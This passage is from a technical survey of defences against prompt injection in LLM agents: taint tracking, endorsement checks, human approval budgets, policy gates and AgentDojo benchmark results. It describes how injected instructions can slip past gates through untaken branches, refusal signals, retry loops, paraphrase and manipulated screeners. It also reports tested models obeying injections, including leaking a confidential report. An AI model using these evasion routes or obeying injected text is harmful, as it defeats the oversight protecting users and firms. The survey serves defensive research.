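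The case for endorsement therefore rests mainly on logic, because a false account number cannot pass an exact comparison with the true one, however the attacker words the email. The experiment gives some idea of how the checks affect task completion. Removing them raised completion on the set of 65 from 80.0% to 98.5% but lowered it on the other suites, partly because the agent could no longer use the endorsement tools to reveal the buttons it needed.

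A smaller test used Anthropic's Claude models without SA-CUA, on ten tasks chosen to be hard. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed eight and twice sent a confidential sales report to someone imitating a colleague. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a rate for either model, but they show that impersonation can still succeed against a commercial model with its default safety classifiers on, and that a stronger model can resist it. An exact comparison with the contact book would have stopped both leaks.

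### Asking a model to judge the value

Exact comparison is inflexible, so developers may prefer to ask another model whether a value looks right. That model could recognise that "Miller Ltd" and "Miller Limited" are probably the same company. Seip and colleagues reject this method because the value can contain an attacker's argument for accepting it, as in the earlier example of a package name, and the judging model would then read that argument. Attackers who adapt their methods have already defeated many model-based filters.

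SA-CUA's prior-knowledge route also depends on a model, but that model never receives the candidate name. The model may produce the wrong package name, and ordinary code would then reject the right one, but the page containing the candidate cannot influence the model to accept it. A model can therefore help form the expectation, as long as ordinary code makes the comparison.

*PrISM* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, uses taint tracking and a model-based detector for different purposes. Its software sits between an agent and its MCP servers and enforces a strict taint-tracking policy. The detector is PromptArmor, the filter described earlier, which the thesis adapts to look for *tool poisoning*, in which an attacker injects instructions into a tool's description or other metadata. With GPT-5.4-mini as the detecting model, the area under the ROC curve was 0.985, meaning that the detector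 would rank a random poisoned tool as more suspicious than a random clean one about 98.5% of the time.

On the InjecAgent test suite, *PrISM* reduced the worst-case attack success rate from 67.75% to 0.13%, but it also reduced what the agent could do by itself. The result is encouraging for strict taint tracking, but it doesn't show that PromptArmor can certify an account number, because the thesis uses PromptArmor to detect poisoned tools.

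Even for tool descriptions, a detector's verdict becomes an endorsement if a clean verdict is enough to admit a description to the privileged model's context. One missed attack would then put an injected instruction there. An operator could instead approve the description once and block any later change, as Chinaei's system does for tool schemas.

### Asking a person

A person can use evidence that the software doesn't have. An employee may know that a supplier finished a job last week, or can phone the supplier to ask about a new bank account. But an employee who reads only the email is exposed to the same false story as a model. The phone number has to come from the firm's records, because a thief who changes the account number on an invoice can change the phone number too.

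People also get tired. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated a reviewer whose attention declines as requests accumulate. The probability *h* that the reviewer catches an unauthorised action is

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93*ᵏ*,

where *L* is the average number of legitimate requests per task and *k* counts earlier attacks and requests. With *L* = 0.6, the reviewer catches about 74% of unauthorised actions at first and 36% after ten earlier attempts. Aljumaily and colleagues chose these numbers and did not measure them on real reviewers.

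Fatigue makes the problem worse, but persistence alone is enough to cause it. A reviewer who always catches 90% of unauthorised actions would still approve at least one of 25 with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%.

The study's remedy is an *approval budget*. After a fixed number of requests in one run, the software refuses any more without asking. The table shows simulated results when the model obeys every injected instruction and the attacker tries every available attack. Severe actions include running shell commands and changing system settings. The *monitor* is code that allows only the actions the user's task requires.

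| Requests allowed per run | Severe actions with human review only | Legitimate tasks completed with human review only | Severe actions with monitor and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% | 0% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |

In this simulation, a budget reduces the damage but cannot replace the monitor. Even with a budget of one request, 17.3% of attacks led to a severe action. When the agent had read untrusted data, having the reviewer check the less severe actions that the monitor allowed still reduced the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a scale of 10. A tight budget also allows sabotage, because an injected instruction could use up the requests and leave none for the employee's genuine payment. The study excludes attacks that only disrupt service.

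Aljumaily and colleagues also ran two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, but with no human reviewer and no taint tracking. With the monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of 156 runs and the larger one in 84%. The attack succeeded in 1.3% and 7.7% of runs, respectively. Every success came from one task, in which the agent wrote a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. The success rates were low partly because the monitor permitted the same actions that the study counted as authorised.

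These runs support using a monitor, but they don't show how many requests a person can review. A separate measurement on the smaller model contradicted the simulation's assumption that models obey stronger attacks more often. The formula for human attention could be just as wrong, so a firm should not take a particular budget from the table. It could first count the approvals its ordinary payments need, then test its reviewers with false invoices.

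### When the evidence is wrong or missing

A thief can corrupt a supplier's record before sending a false invoice. Suppose an email announces that Miller Ltd has changed banks, and someone updates the record without phoning to confirm. When the false invoice arrives, its account number matches the record, so it passes the check. Changing a supplier's account is therefore also a privileged action, and it needs stricter checks than a single payment because every later payment will rely on it. A thief can similarly corrupt a contact book that an agent fills from incoming emails.

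Seip and colleagues exclude attacks on trusted sources from their guarantee. They also use GitHub as a reference for the names of software projects, although anyone can publish there, because some of those names have no better source. An attacker who got a malicious project into the right search results might influence the expectation. Honest sources can also be out of date. If Miller Ltd really has changed banks, a genuine invoice will fail the comparison until the firm has confirmed the new account.

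Some facts have no independent source. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to buy a laptop that meets some condition, when the seller's description is the only evidence of whether it does. A plumber's invoice for an emergency repair is similar, since nobody agreed a price in advance. SA-CUA's policy does not restrict the agent's final answer, so it can still show the user an unverified value and let them decide whether to believe the seller.

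## Influence that reaches an action without passing the transform

The gate compares each argument of a call with a record of what influenced that argument. If the record is incomplete, a payment can satisfy its policy even though an untrusted email determined it. This can happen when every transform works correctly, because the untrusted data reaches the action by a route the record doesn't cover.

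### Choosing from a trusted list

The software build log in Santos-Grueiro's example could also lead an agent to run SQL on a production system, raise its own retry limit or repeat a write to production. Each of these can happen even when none of the log's text appears in the call.

As with the choice between `pay` and `refund`, a check on where the characters came from cannot detect this, because influence depends on what the agent would otherwise have done. Write call(*x*) for the agent's next call after reading log *x*, and *x₀* for a neutral log in the same format. The log influenced the call if

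call(*x*) ≠ call(*x₀*),

which includes the case where only one of the two logs leads to a call. If the model's output is partly random, the comparison is between probabilities.

A gate cannot rerun the agent on every possible log, so CXI relies on a cautious record of possible influences. CXI refuses a call if that record is out of date or ambiguous, or if software had to repair the format of a protected argument. Such repairs are common when a model's output doesn't quite match the format a tool expects, and they can hide where a value came from.

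Writing the plan before reading any untrusted data does not always prevent this kind of choice. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model never saw the file, but it wrote a plan with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The attack succeeded in two runs, while no attack succeeded with the policy checks on.

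### Rewording

The easiest way to track untrusted text is to look for copies of it. Version 0.7.4 of zeptoclaw, an open-source personal assistant, does this for data from the internet. When one of three network tools returns a result, the software stores the first 200 bytes. Before running a shell command, it searches the command for the stored text and blocks it if there is a match.

This check works in the project's own tests, where a web page consists of one short command and the agent runs exactly that command. With a longer page, the shell command would have to contain all of the first 200 bytes to be caught, so an injected command further down the page gets through even if the agent copies it exactly.

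The software also compares text in two different encodings, a mismatch like those that defeat SQL filters. It converts the command to JSON before searching it, which replaces each line break with a backslash and the letter n, but it stores the page as it arrived. A page with a line break in its first 200 bytes can therefore never match.

A developer could fix both faults, but no search for copied text can find a paraphrase. If a model summarises an email as "the supplier has moved to a new bank", the summary may contain none of the email's words and still change what the assistant does next.

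Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to follow meaning instead. Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for several kinds of evidence that a source influenced a sink:

1. It adds a unique marker to the source and looks for that marker in the tool call.
2. It looks for characters that the source and an argument share in the same order.
3. It compares their meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small model computes from text.
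4. It makes the same comparison with separate passages of the source, so that one injected paragraph isn't lost in a long page.
5. If it has found nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source.

The last question can reveal influence on the choice of tool, even though that influence leaves no text behind. But the answer is a model's prediction, and the same model supplies the confidence score.

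Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data influences the sink in half the scenarios. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES.

| Evidence needed | Scenarios with influence | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Copied text | 45 | 45 | 36 |
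| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| One passage of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Prediction without the source | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Total | 200 | 187 | 108 |

NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios, and the baseline raised 106. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for the baseline.

The comparison provides little evidence about FIDES as a defence. The baseline looks for known paths from sources to sinks, whereas the basic rule of Costa and colleagues labels every call with everything in the conversation. Within a single session, that rule would catch all these influences but raise many more false alarms. The baseline also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, possibly because of how it was connected to them. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses.

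NeuroTaint's own score also needs careful interpretation, because the labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, which may differ from what happened when it ran. The share of cases NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to the stronger model stopping some attacks before they reached a sink, which left no influence to find in those cases.

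NeuroTaint analyses the log offline after a run is complete. This keeps the burden on the user low, with about a quarter of a second of later processing per step. A firm could use it to find which email led to a payment, but only after the money had gone. Moving the same checks into the gate would make the gate depend on estimates of meaning, and an attacker could look for wording that falls just below the threshold. Ten of the 13 misses already came from repeated paraphrase or delayed reuse.

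### Branches that did not run

Software can track influence more exactly when the agent's plan is a program, but it has to handle conditions correctly. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's interpreter. When a secret determines whether a branch runs, the interpreter marks as secret the variables that the branch changes, but only if it runs.

In their example, a variable called `rich` starts as true, and the program sets it to false only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, that assignment never happens, so `rich` keeps its public label. The program can then email an outsider only if `rich` is true, which reveals that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this pattern since the 1970s.

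The example concerns secrets, and Garby and colleagues do not report a matching attack on integrity. Applied to untrusted labels, however, the same rule would let an email decide a payment through quite ordinary code:

```
ok = True
if problem_reported:        # answer taken from the email
    ok = False
if ok:
    pay(account, amount, memo)
```

If the email reports no problem, the first branch doesn't run and `ok` keeps the label T. The program then makes the payment based on a condition that looks trusted. If the model had written `if not problem_reported: pay(...)`, the interpreter would have detected an untrusted condition and could have refused the call. The two programs do the same thing, and the model may write either.

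LLMbda avoids the problem because its programs cannot overwrite a variable. A program has to compute `ok` as the result of the whole conditional, and that result takes the condition's label whichever branch runs.

The conversation with the model is an exception, because a program can add messages to it inside a branch. If the branch condition is secret and the conversation is public, LLMbda stops the program when it tries to add a message. An observer may still learn one bit from whether the program stopped. Garby and colleagues accept this leak because the damage in CaMeL came from being able to repeat such a leak without limit.

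*SPA* checks the whole plan before any step runs. It labels each step inside a branch or loop by joining the condition's label with the labels of the step's inputs. The advance check can cover both branches, so it doesn't depend on which one the email causes to run. *SPA* rejects any plan whose payment depends on an untrusted answer, unless the policy permits that dependence.

### Retries

The second finding on CaMeL is that nothing tracks labels in the loop that prompts the model for a new plan after an error, because the loop runs outside the interpreter. As described earlier, Garby and colleagues used this loop to show how a secret could leak one bit at a time.

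The danger to integrity comes from error messages. Suppose a plan fails to convert part of an email to a number, and the error message quotes the text that caused the failure. The privileged model receives this message before it writes the next plan. But each attempt starts without an untrusted label, so the interpreter treats the new plan as though only the user had influenced it.

According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper acknowledges this and limits the effect by censoring the messages, but they object that censorship gives no formal guarantee. Even an empty message would signal to the model that the plan had failed, and an email's author may be able to cause that failure on purpose. The CaMeL paper calls a formal treatment of its design a "crucial direction" for further work.

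In the banking agent built on LLMbda, the model does all its retries on invented data, so no real email can affect the error messages. The final program then runs once, which also avoids the risk of retrying a live plan and repeating a payment that the first attempt already made.

As a result, the model cannot repair the program when real data differ from the invented data. LLMbda also has no built-in error handling, and the practice runs do not reveal violations of the label rules.

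### Stored text

The payment policy allows untrusted text in the memo because the payment service only stores it. Santos-Grueiro calls such text *opaque data*. An agent may copy a line from a log into a comment as evidence, but the same line does not count as approval in an approval field. If another agent, a bot or a memory system that can cause side effects later reads the comment, the text must count as untrusted again.

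The label therefore has to last as long as the text. Suppose a second assistant reads the month's payments and adjusts the firm's budgets. If the payment database stores memos without labels, this assistant has to treat every memo as untrusted, including those that employees wrote. If it trusts everything in the database because the firm owns it, it also trusts text from suppliers just because that text was stored there.

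*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for private data. If one tool may send private messages and another returns sent messages labelled as public, a message that users send to themselves would lose its private label when the second tool returns it. zeptoclaw has a similar gap for integrity, because it puts no network label on text read from a file, even if the agent saved a web page there earlier.

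SPA stores a label with each saved item and restores it on retrieval. NeuroTaint does much the same and also saves its graph of sources and actions between sessions. In one test scenario, an agent stores a financial forecast on the first day and uses it in a report on the fourth, and NeuroTaint traces the report back to the original document. Detection was still harder after a delay. On Mem0, a memory system for agents, NeuroTaint found seven of ten influences, its lowest rate on any framework.

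### Refusals

A blocked call returns no data, but the agent learns that the gate blocked it. Chinaei calls the use of this information *causality laundering*. In his example, an agent follows an injected instruction to read a protected password file, and the policy correctly blocks the call. The reply is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", so the agent can infer that the file exists. It then emails this fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file, so a tracker that follows only returned data does not flag it.

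One refusal reveals little, but an agent can make many attempts. If each attempt has two possible outcomes, *k* attempts can reveal up to *k* bits. For example, an injected instruction could have the payment assistant try to pay 50 companies in turn. If the gate's replies differ for known and unknown suppliers, they reveal which of the 50 the firm deals with, even if no payment is made. The agent can also disguise the results before sending them, for instance by using a calculator tool to turn them into a number.

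Refusals can affect integrity too. An attacker may want a legitimate call to fail if the agent is likely to try a less protected tool instead. CXI's rule for invocations covers this in principle, since it forbids untrusted data from determining retries or the order of calls.

Chinaei's system, ARM, records each refused call and links it to the next tool call, because the refusal may have influenced that call. A policy can block the later call if it leads to a sensitive sink. Such a policy will sometimes block a harmless call that happened to follow a refusal. It could also miss an attack if ARM links the refusal only to the next call, because the agent could make an unrelated call first.

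ARM blocked all three scenarios in Chinaei's evaluation, and a simpler tracker missed all three. Only one scenario involved a refusal, so the test demonstrates the idea but doesn't measure how often the rule would interrupt ordinary work.

A gate can also reveal less by giving the same reply to every refused call and recording the reason only in the operator's log. The reply would still show the agent that the call had failed, but not what to correct. If `invoice_amount` had not run, for example, the model might propose the same incomplete payment again. The firm's software could handle such routine omissions before the call reaches the gate.

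### When everything becomes untrusted

Each of these repairs adds influences to the record, so an agent that reads widely will soon have an untrusted label on everything it does. Zhong and colleagues call this *label creep*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem, and says that for now a model's output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. An assistant that opened a newsletter before paying a supplier would then be unable to pay, even if the newsletter had no effect on the payment.

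*Selective propagation* tries to leave such irrelevant inputs out. In RTBAS, a component called a screener first decides which parts of the history the next step needs. The software joins the labels of those parts to get a label ℓ. It then hides every part *r* of the history unless

label(*r*) ⊔ ℓ = ℓ.

With only the labels T and U, ℓ is T if the screener selects only trusted parts, and the model then writes its next call with no untrusted text in its input. If the screener selects any untrusted part, ℓ is U. The model's input then includes everything, but a payment needs the user's confirmation.

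Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first is a language model that reads the history and lists the relevant parts. The second has the agent draft its next message, then estimates which parts of the history the draft depends on. It uses the attention scores of a smaller model, which measure how strongly each output word draws on each input word. The second screener was right in 81% of test cases.

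They argue that the screener's mistakes cannot compromise security. If the screener overlooks the invoice, the software hides it and the model has no amount to pay. This is much safer than estimating the label and leaving the text in view, because the model cannot follow instructions in text it does not see.

The argument has a gap, however, because the screener reads the untrusted text. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay unless the supplier has reported a delay. The supplier's email might cause the screener to classify it as irrelevant. The software would then hide the email, and the model might pay because the remaining history contains no report of a delay. The call would carry the label T, although the email had determined which version of the history the model received. With two labels, this gives the sender at most one bit of influence per step, but one bit can be enough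 to release a payment.

RTBAS also depends on the labels it starts with. It stopped every attack that violated its policy in AgentDojo, but in one case a possible injection was inside text labelled as the user's own, so RTBAS did not track it. Selective propagation did not help with tasks that actually depend on untrusted text. In the Slack-based tests, where agents often have to act on what a website says, the two versions completed only 22% and 33% of tasks with no attack and no user to confirm calls. On banking tasks, the language-model screener roughly doubled both the price and the running time.

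The idea of dropping irrelevant labels is older than RTBAS. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, describes a method that propagates only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. According to Costa and colleagues, the method identifies the influential messages and generates the response again from those alone. In tests with an agent, it did better than asking the model to predict the output's label in more than 85% of cases. Zhong and colleagues object that it needs too many extra model calls, which they put at 16 to 64 for a typical system with four to six levels of labels.

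When the model generates the response again, it no longer sees the omitted text. But the software examined that text to decide what to omit, so the text can still influence the response through that decision, as it can with the screener.

*GIF* (2026) provides even less certainty because it measures influence while the text stays in the context. It slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measures how much the probabilities of different outputs shift. If they barely shift, the passage counts as having little influence, and a policy can ignore influence below a chosen limit.

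Such a measurement covers only small changes to one particular email, not every email that an attacker could have sent instead. The noninterference theorems do cover every alternative, for programs that never endorse anything. A small shift in probability may also be enough to change a close decision between paying and waiting.

A firm could reasonably use these measurements to decide which payments an employee should review first, but it should still take the account number from the supplier records.

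## Attacks stopped and tasks lost in tests

Each label a system adds can cause its gate to refuse more calls. A test therefore has to count both the attacks the gate stops and the tasks the agent can no longer finish. Most published tests of these systems use AgentDojo.

### How AgentDojo scores a run

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments in which an agent can read and change data such as emails, bank transactions and hotel bookings. Each environment has a set of user tasks and a set of attacker goals, and the test pairs every task with every goal.

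| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

One banking test pairs a user's request that the agent pay a bill stored in a file with an attacker's goal of having it send as much money as possible to another account. The software places the attack text in something the agent will read during the task and an outsider could plausibly have written, such as the body of an email or a web page.

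After the run, ordinary code inspects the agent's answer and compares the environment before and after. One function decides whether the agent completed the user's task, and another decides whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The test produces three figures:

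- *benign utility*, the share of user tasks completed with no attack present;
- *utility under attack*, the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- *attack success rate*, the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker goal as if the user had requested it, which shows whether the agent could achieve the goal at all. Later versions contain more than 900 pairs. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used the suite to compare 13 models from six providers.

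### What fixed attacks leave untested

AgentDojo's standard attack tells the model to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues found that choosing the best of four wordings for each task raised the success rate by about ten points. They regard any fixed set of attacks as unsatisfactory, and Nasr and colleagues later supported this view with adaptive attacks on filters.

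The wording of an attack doesn't affect a gate's decision, so an attacker adapts to a gate by choosing a different goal. An attacker who had read the payment policy in the earlier example would raise the invoice total to just below the supplier's limit instead of asking for a transfer to a new account. AgentDojo would record this as a successful attack only if it matched one of the benchmark's listed goals.

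Debenedetti and colleagues name two other gaps. A hotel's listing could cause the agent to recommend that hotel every time, which changes a result without adding a tool call. An attacker could also use an injection to make the agent wait for a later task that needs more powerful tools. The 2024 version of AgentDojo doesn't test this because it never gives an agent several tasks in the same conversation.

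Results for a simple defence, the *tool filter*, show how much the score depends on the choice of goals. The filter has the model choose the tools it needs before reading any untrusted data, then removes the rest. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, because many user tasks only require reading data, while the attacks require sending or changing something. But in 17% of the pairs of user tasks and attacks, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

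*Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that the model has already followed an injected instruction and inserts the attacker's tool call directly, so the test doesn't depend on how the attack is worded. This assumption is harsh but plausible, as the paper cites a competition in which all 13 frontier models tested followed some injections, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks.

Across 609 pairs and 1,218 executions, 18 attacks succeeded despite the paper's enforcement layer. Four used a combination of actions that the policy should have prohibited but did not mention. Two changed a scheduled payment during a task that called for that kind of change. Inserting the attack's calls tests a gate better than relying on a fixed text to fool the model, but the calls still come from AgentDojo's list and are not tailored to the policy.

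### FIDES with and without its policy

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o and o1. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They compared FIDES with a basic agent, whose model reads every tool result, and a variable-passing agent, which hides untrusted results from its model and gives it no way to inspect them. The table gives the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed without an attack, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the number of successful attacks after Costa and colleagues reviewed AgentDojo's verdicts by hand.

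| Agent | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Variable passing | Off | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 | 0 |
| Variable passing | On | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

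The tool filter allowed 20 attacks, about as many as FIDES did without its checks. FIDES needs the checks because its planner can reveal a hidden variable and then follow an instruction inside it.

Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without policy checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with checks, recovering 8 of the 42 points lost. With o1, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points.

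Costa and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the plan depends on data. In some tasks, the user's request determines every step, although a quarantined model may have to summarise or extract something. In *data-dependent* tasks, the agent has to read a result before deciding what to do next. These make up 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 44% in banking and 43% in Slack.

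FIDES should be able to complete every task that isn't data-dependent. In banking, 56% of tasks meet that condition and FIDES completed 52.5% of all tasks, so most of those it failed were ones the policy is meant to refuse. Many of the refused tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In travel, FIDES completed only 41% of tasks with GPT-4o but 68% with o1. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made needless calls, and o1 avoided much of this under the same policy.

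The zeros in the last column depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES with checks on and 14 against the variable-passing agent, but Costa and colleagues discounted them all. In some cases, AgentDojo had counted a call that the gate blocked. In others, the agent had sent a Slack message that the policy allowed, or had only changed some text. These corrections are reasonable for judging whether the policy held, but a user might still count an unwanted Slack message as a successful attack.

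AgentDojo scores can also overstate how useful an agent is. The variable-passing agent couldn't read the data, yet it completed some data-dependent tasks, either by guessing or because doing nothing happened to be correct.

AgentDojo supplies no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This gives a clear baseline, but it relies on knowing where the attacks will be, which a firm labelling its own inbox does not. If the firm labels more fields as untrusted, it will probably lose more tasks, and if it labels fewer, it may miss an attack.

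Two papers from February 2026 repeated parts of the comparison, also with older models. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent, which then completed 33.2% of tasks with no attack and 34.4% under attack. The paper's own policy, which tracks where each argument came from, let the agent complete 62.5% and 63.8%. The gap illustrates how many tasks can be lost when a policy judges a call by its whole context. The test does not fairly measure FIDES as a whole, because AgentDojo's agent apparently lacked the hidden variables that FIDES uses.

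*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) ran FIDES with o3-mini and o4-mini, and let a person approve calls that failed the policy. FIDES needed 1.7 times fewer approvals than a basic agent with the same kind of checks, and completed a similar share of tasks. The paper's own planner, Prudentia, needed fewer still. The approval count is useful because, in practice, a call refused in AgentDojo would often become a question to an employee.

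### The banking comparison

Garby and colleagues tested newer models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They compared Randori, their agent written in LLMbda, with CaMeL. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times against each of the nine attacks. They also ran Randori without endorsement and CaMeL with its policy off.

The table divides the 144 pairs into two categories. In the 97 Category A pairs, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call. For example, an attacker might try to steal money when the user wants a summary of recent transactions. In the 47 Category B pairs, the plan could be enough to carry out the attack.

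| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks, A | Successful attacks, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 65.0% | 0 of 291 | 2 of 141 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 63.4% | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 59.5% | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 60.2% | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
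| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 56.2% | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policy off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 71.1% | 1 of 99 | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policy off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 72.2% | 1 of 241 | 3 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policy on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 30.0% | 0 of 97 | 0 of 134 |
| CaMeL, policy on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 41.5% | 0 of 216 | 0 of 141 |

Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, and its rows count only those that did.

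Garby and colleagues present the CaMeL rows as a trade-off between security and useful work. With no attack present, the policy reduced the number of completed runs from 66 to 36 out of 96. Attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 runs with the policy off and in none of 588 with it on, because writing the plan before reading any data had already defeated nearly all of them, including most of Category B. The table therefore shows the loss of useful work much more clearly than the added protection.

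Garby and colleagues report a similar loss with TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules through Haskell's type system. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy on, partly because Randori allows data flows that CaMeL refuses. Randori implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and its model may endorse the contents of a file in advance.

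Without endorsement, Randori completed six fewer of 48 runs with Qwen and five fewer with MiMo. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read a file and then act on its contents, which the policy forbids unless the plan endorses them. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this permission. Both used the same pair of task and attack, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file and the attacker has replaced the file with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the gate blocks this attack, but it would also block payment of the genuine bill.

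The earlier CaMeL paper identified the same case and placed it outside its threat model. Distinguishing the false request from the genuine one takes independent evidence about the payee. SA-CUA requires this evidence, but the requirement also prevents it from completing many ordinary tasks.

### What CXI counts as an escape

Santos-Grueiro reports refusals, failures and completed tasks separately, which makes the losses easier to trace. The CXI evaluation on AgentDojo recorded 199 safe task completions in 720 episodes (28%). Those episodes cover six defence conditions, so 28% is not the full system's completion rate. CXI's complete gate permitted execution 204 times across the conditions that used it.

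A second test gave coding agents 400 repository tasks, with these results:

| Outcome | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 231 | 57.8% |
| Software could not parse the model's output | 73 | 18.3% |
| Refused because no validator had authorised the effect | 61 | 15.3% |
| Authorised and executed, but the task was not achieved | 35 | 8.8% |

More tasks failed because of badly formatted output (73) than because of a refusal (61). A better model or a more forgiving parser might recover some of the 73, provided that software rechecks any protected argument it repairs. The refusals result more directly from the policy, although some may have been correct.

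Neither test recorded an *escape*, which Santos-Grueiro defines as an argument, a call or an effect that reaches the receiving program without the authority the policy requires. A harmful action that the policy allows is not an escape, so a bad patch that a validator wrongly approved would not count as one. The result also assumes that the records of influence are complete and that nothing can bypass the gate.

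In a separate review, all 40 representative tasks passed the authorisation gate, but only 29 met their requirements without further review. Some of the other 11 lacked regression tests, and others needed someone to examine an installation script or the scope of an approval.

Unlike the banking comparison, the CXI evaluation includes tests with many unauthorised actions for the gate to block. When Santos-Grueiro offered models a choice between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, they picked the unauthorised one in 196 of 300 adversarial trials and 407 of 522 stress trials, and the gate blocked it every time. In another 192 cases, an agent whose output only had to match a schema always performed an unauthorised action, while CXI's gate blocked all of these actions and allowed every legitimate call.

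Santos-Grueiro also tested 20 attack cases with parts of the mechanism removed. The complete gate stopped all 20. An approximation of argument-level tracking stopped 12, permissions for single arguments without a ledger of calls stopped 10, and a ledger without the argument check stopped 8. The results show that each part does something the others don't, but these test sets are small and were written for CXI, so they provide little evidence of how often such attacks occur.

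### Reading a result of zero

Suppose that each attack has the same probability *p* of getting past a defence, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 400 attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the defence's failure rate is about 0.75%, or 7.5 attacks in every 1,000. A defence with that failure rate would still have a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 400.

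The code-agent benchmark does not quite support even this figure, because the gate never received an action to judge in the 73 episodes with unparseable output. The other 327 episodes would give a bound of about 0.9%, again if they were independent.

Repeated runs of the same task are not independent. They share the same request, data, attack text and policy. If a policy has no rule for one argument, an attack on that argument may succeed in every run, and if the rule is correct, it may fail in every run. The repetitions then reveal how much the model's output varies, but they add almost nothing about the policy. When each task has *k* runs whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the *n* runs are worth roughly

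*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 141 Category B runs for one model consist of 47 pairs repeated three times. If the three outcomes always agree, ρ is 1 and the 141 runs are worth only 47.

Garby and colleagues calculate their intervals on this basis. For 141 attacks resisted out of 141, they report a resistance rate between 92.4% and 100%, so up to 7.6% of such attacks might succeed. Treating all 141 runs as independent would have lowered that limit to 2.7%. Even 47 overstates the number of independent tests, because the pairs reuse the same 16 tasks and nine attacker goals. The completion rates also rest on few distinct cases. Randori's 75% with GPT-5.2 has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, because it is based on 16 tasks.

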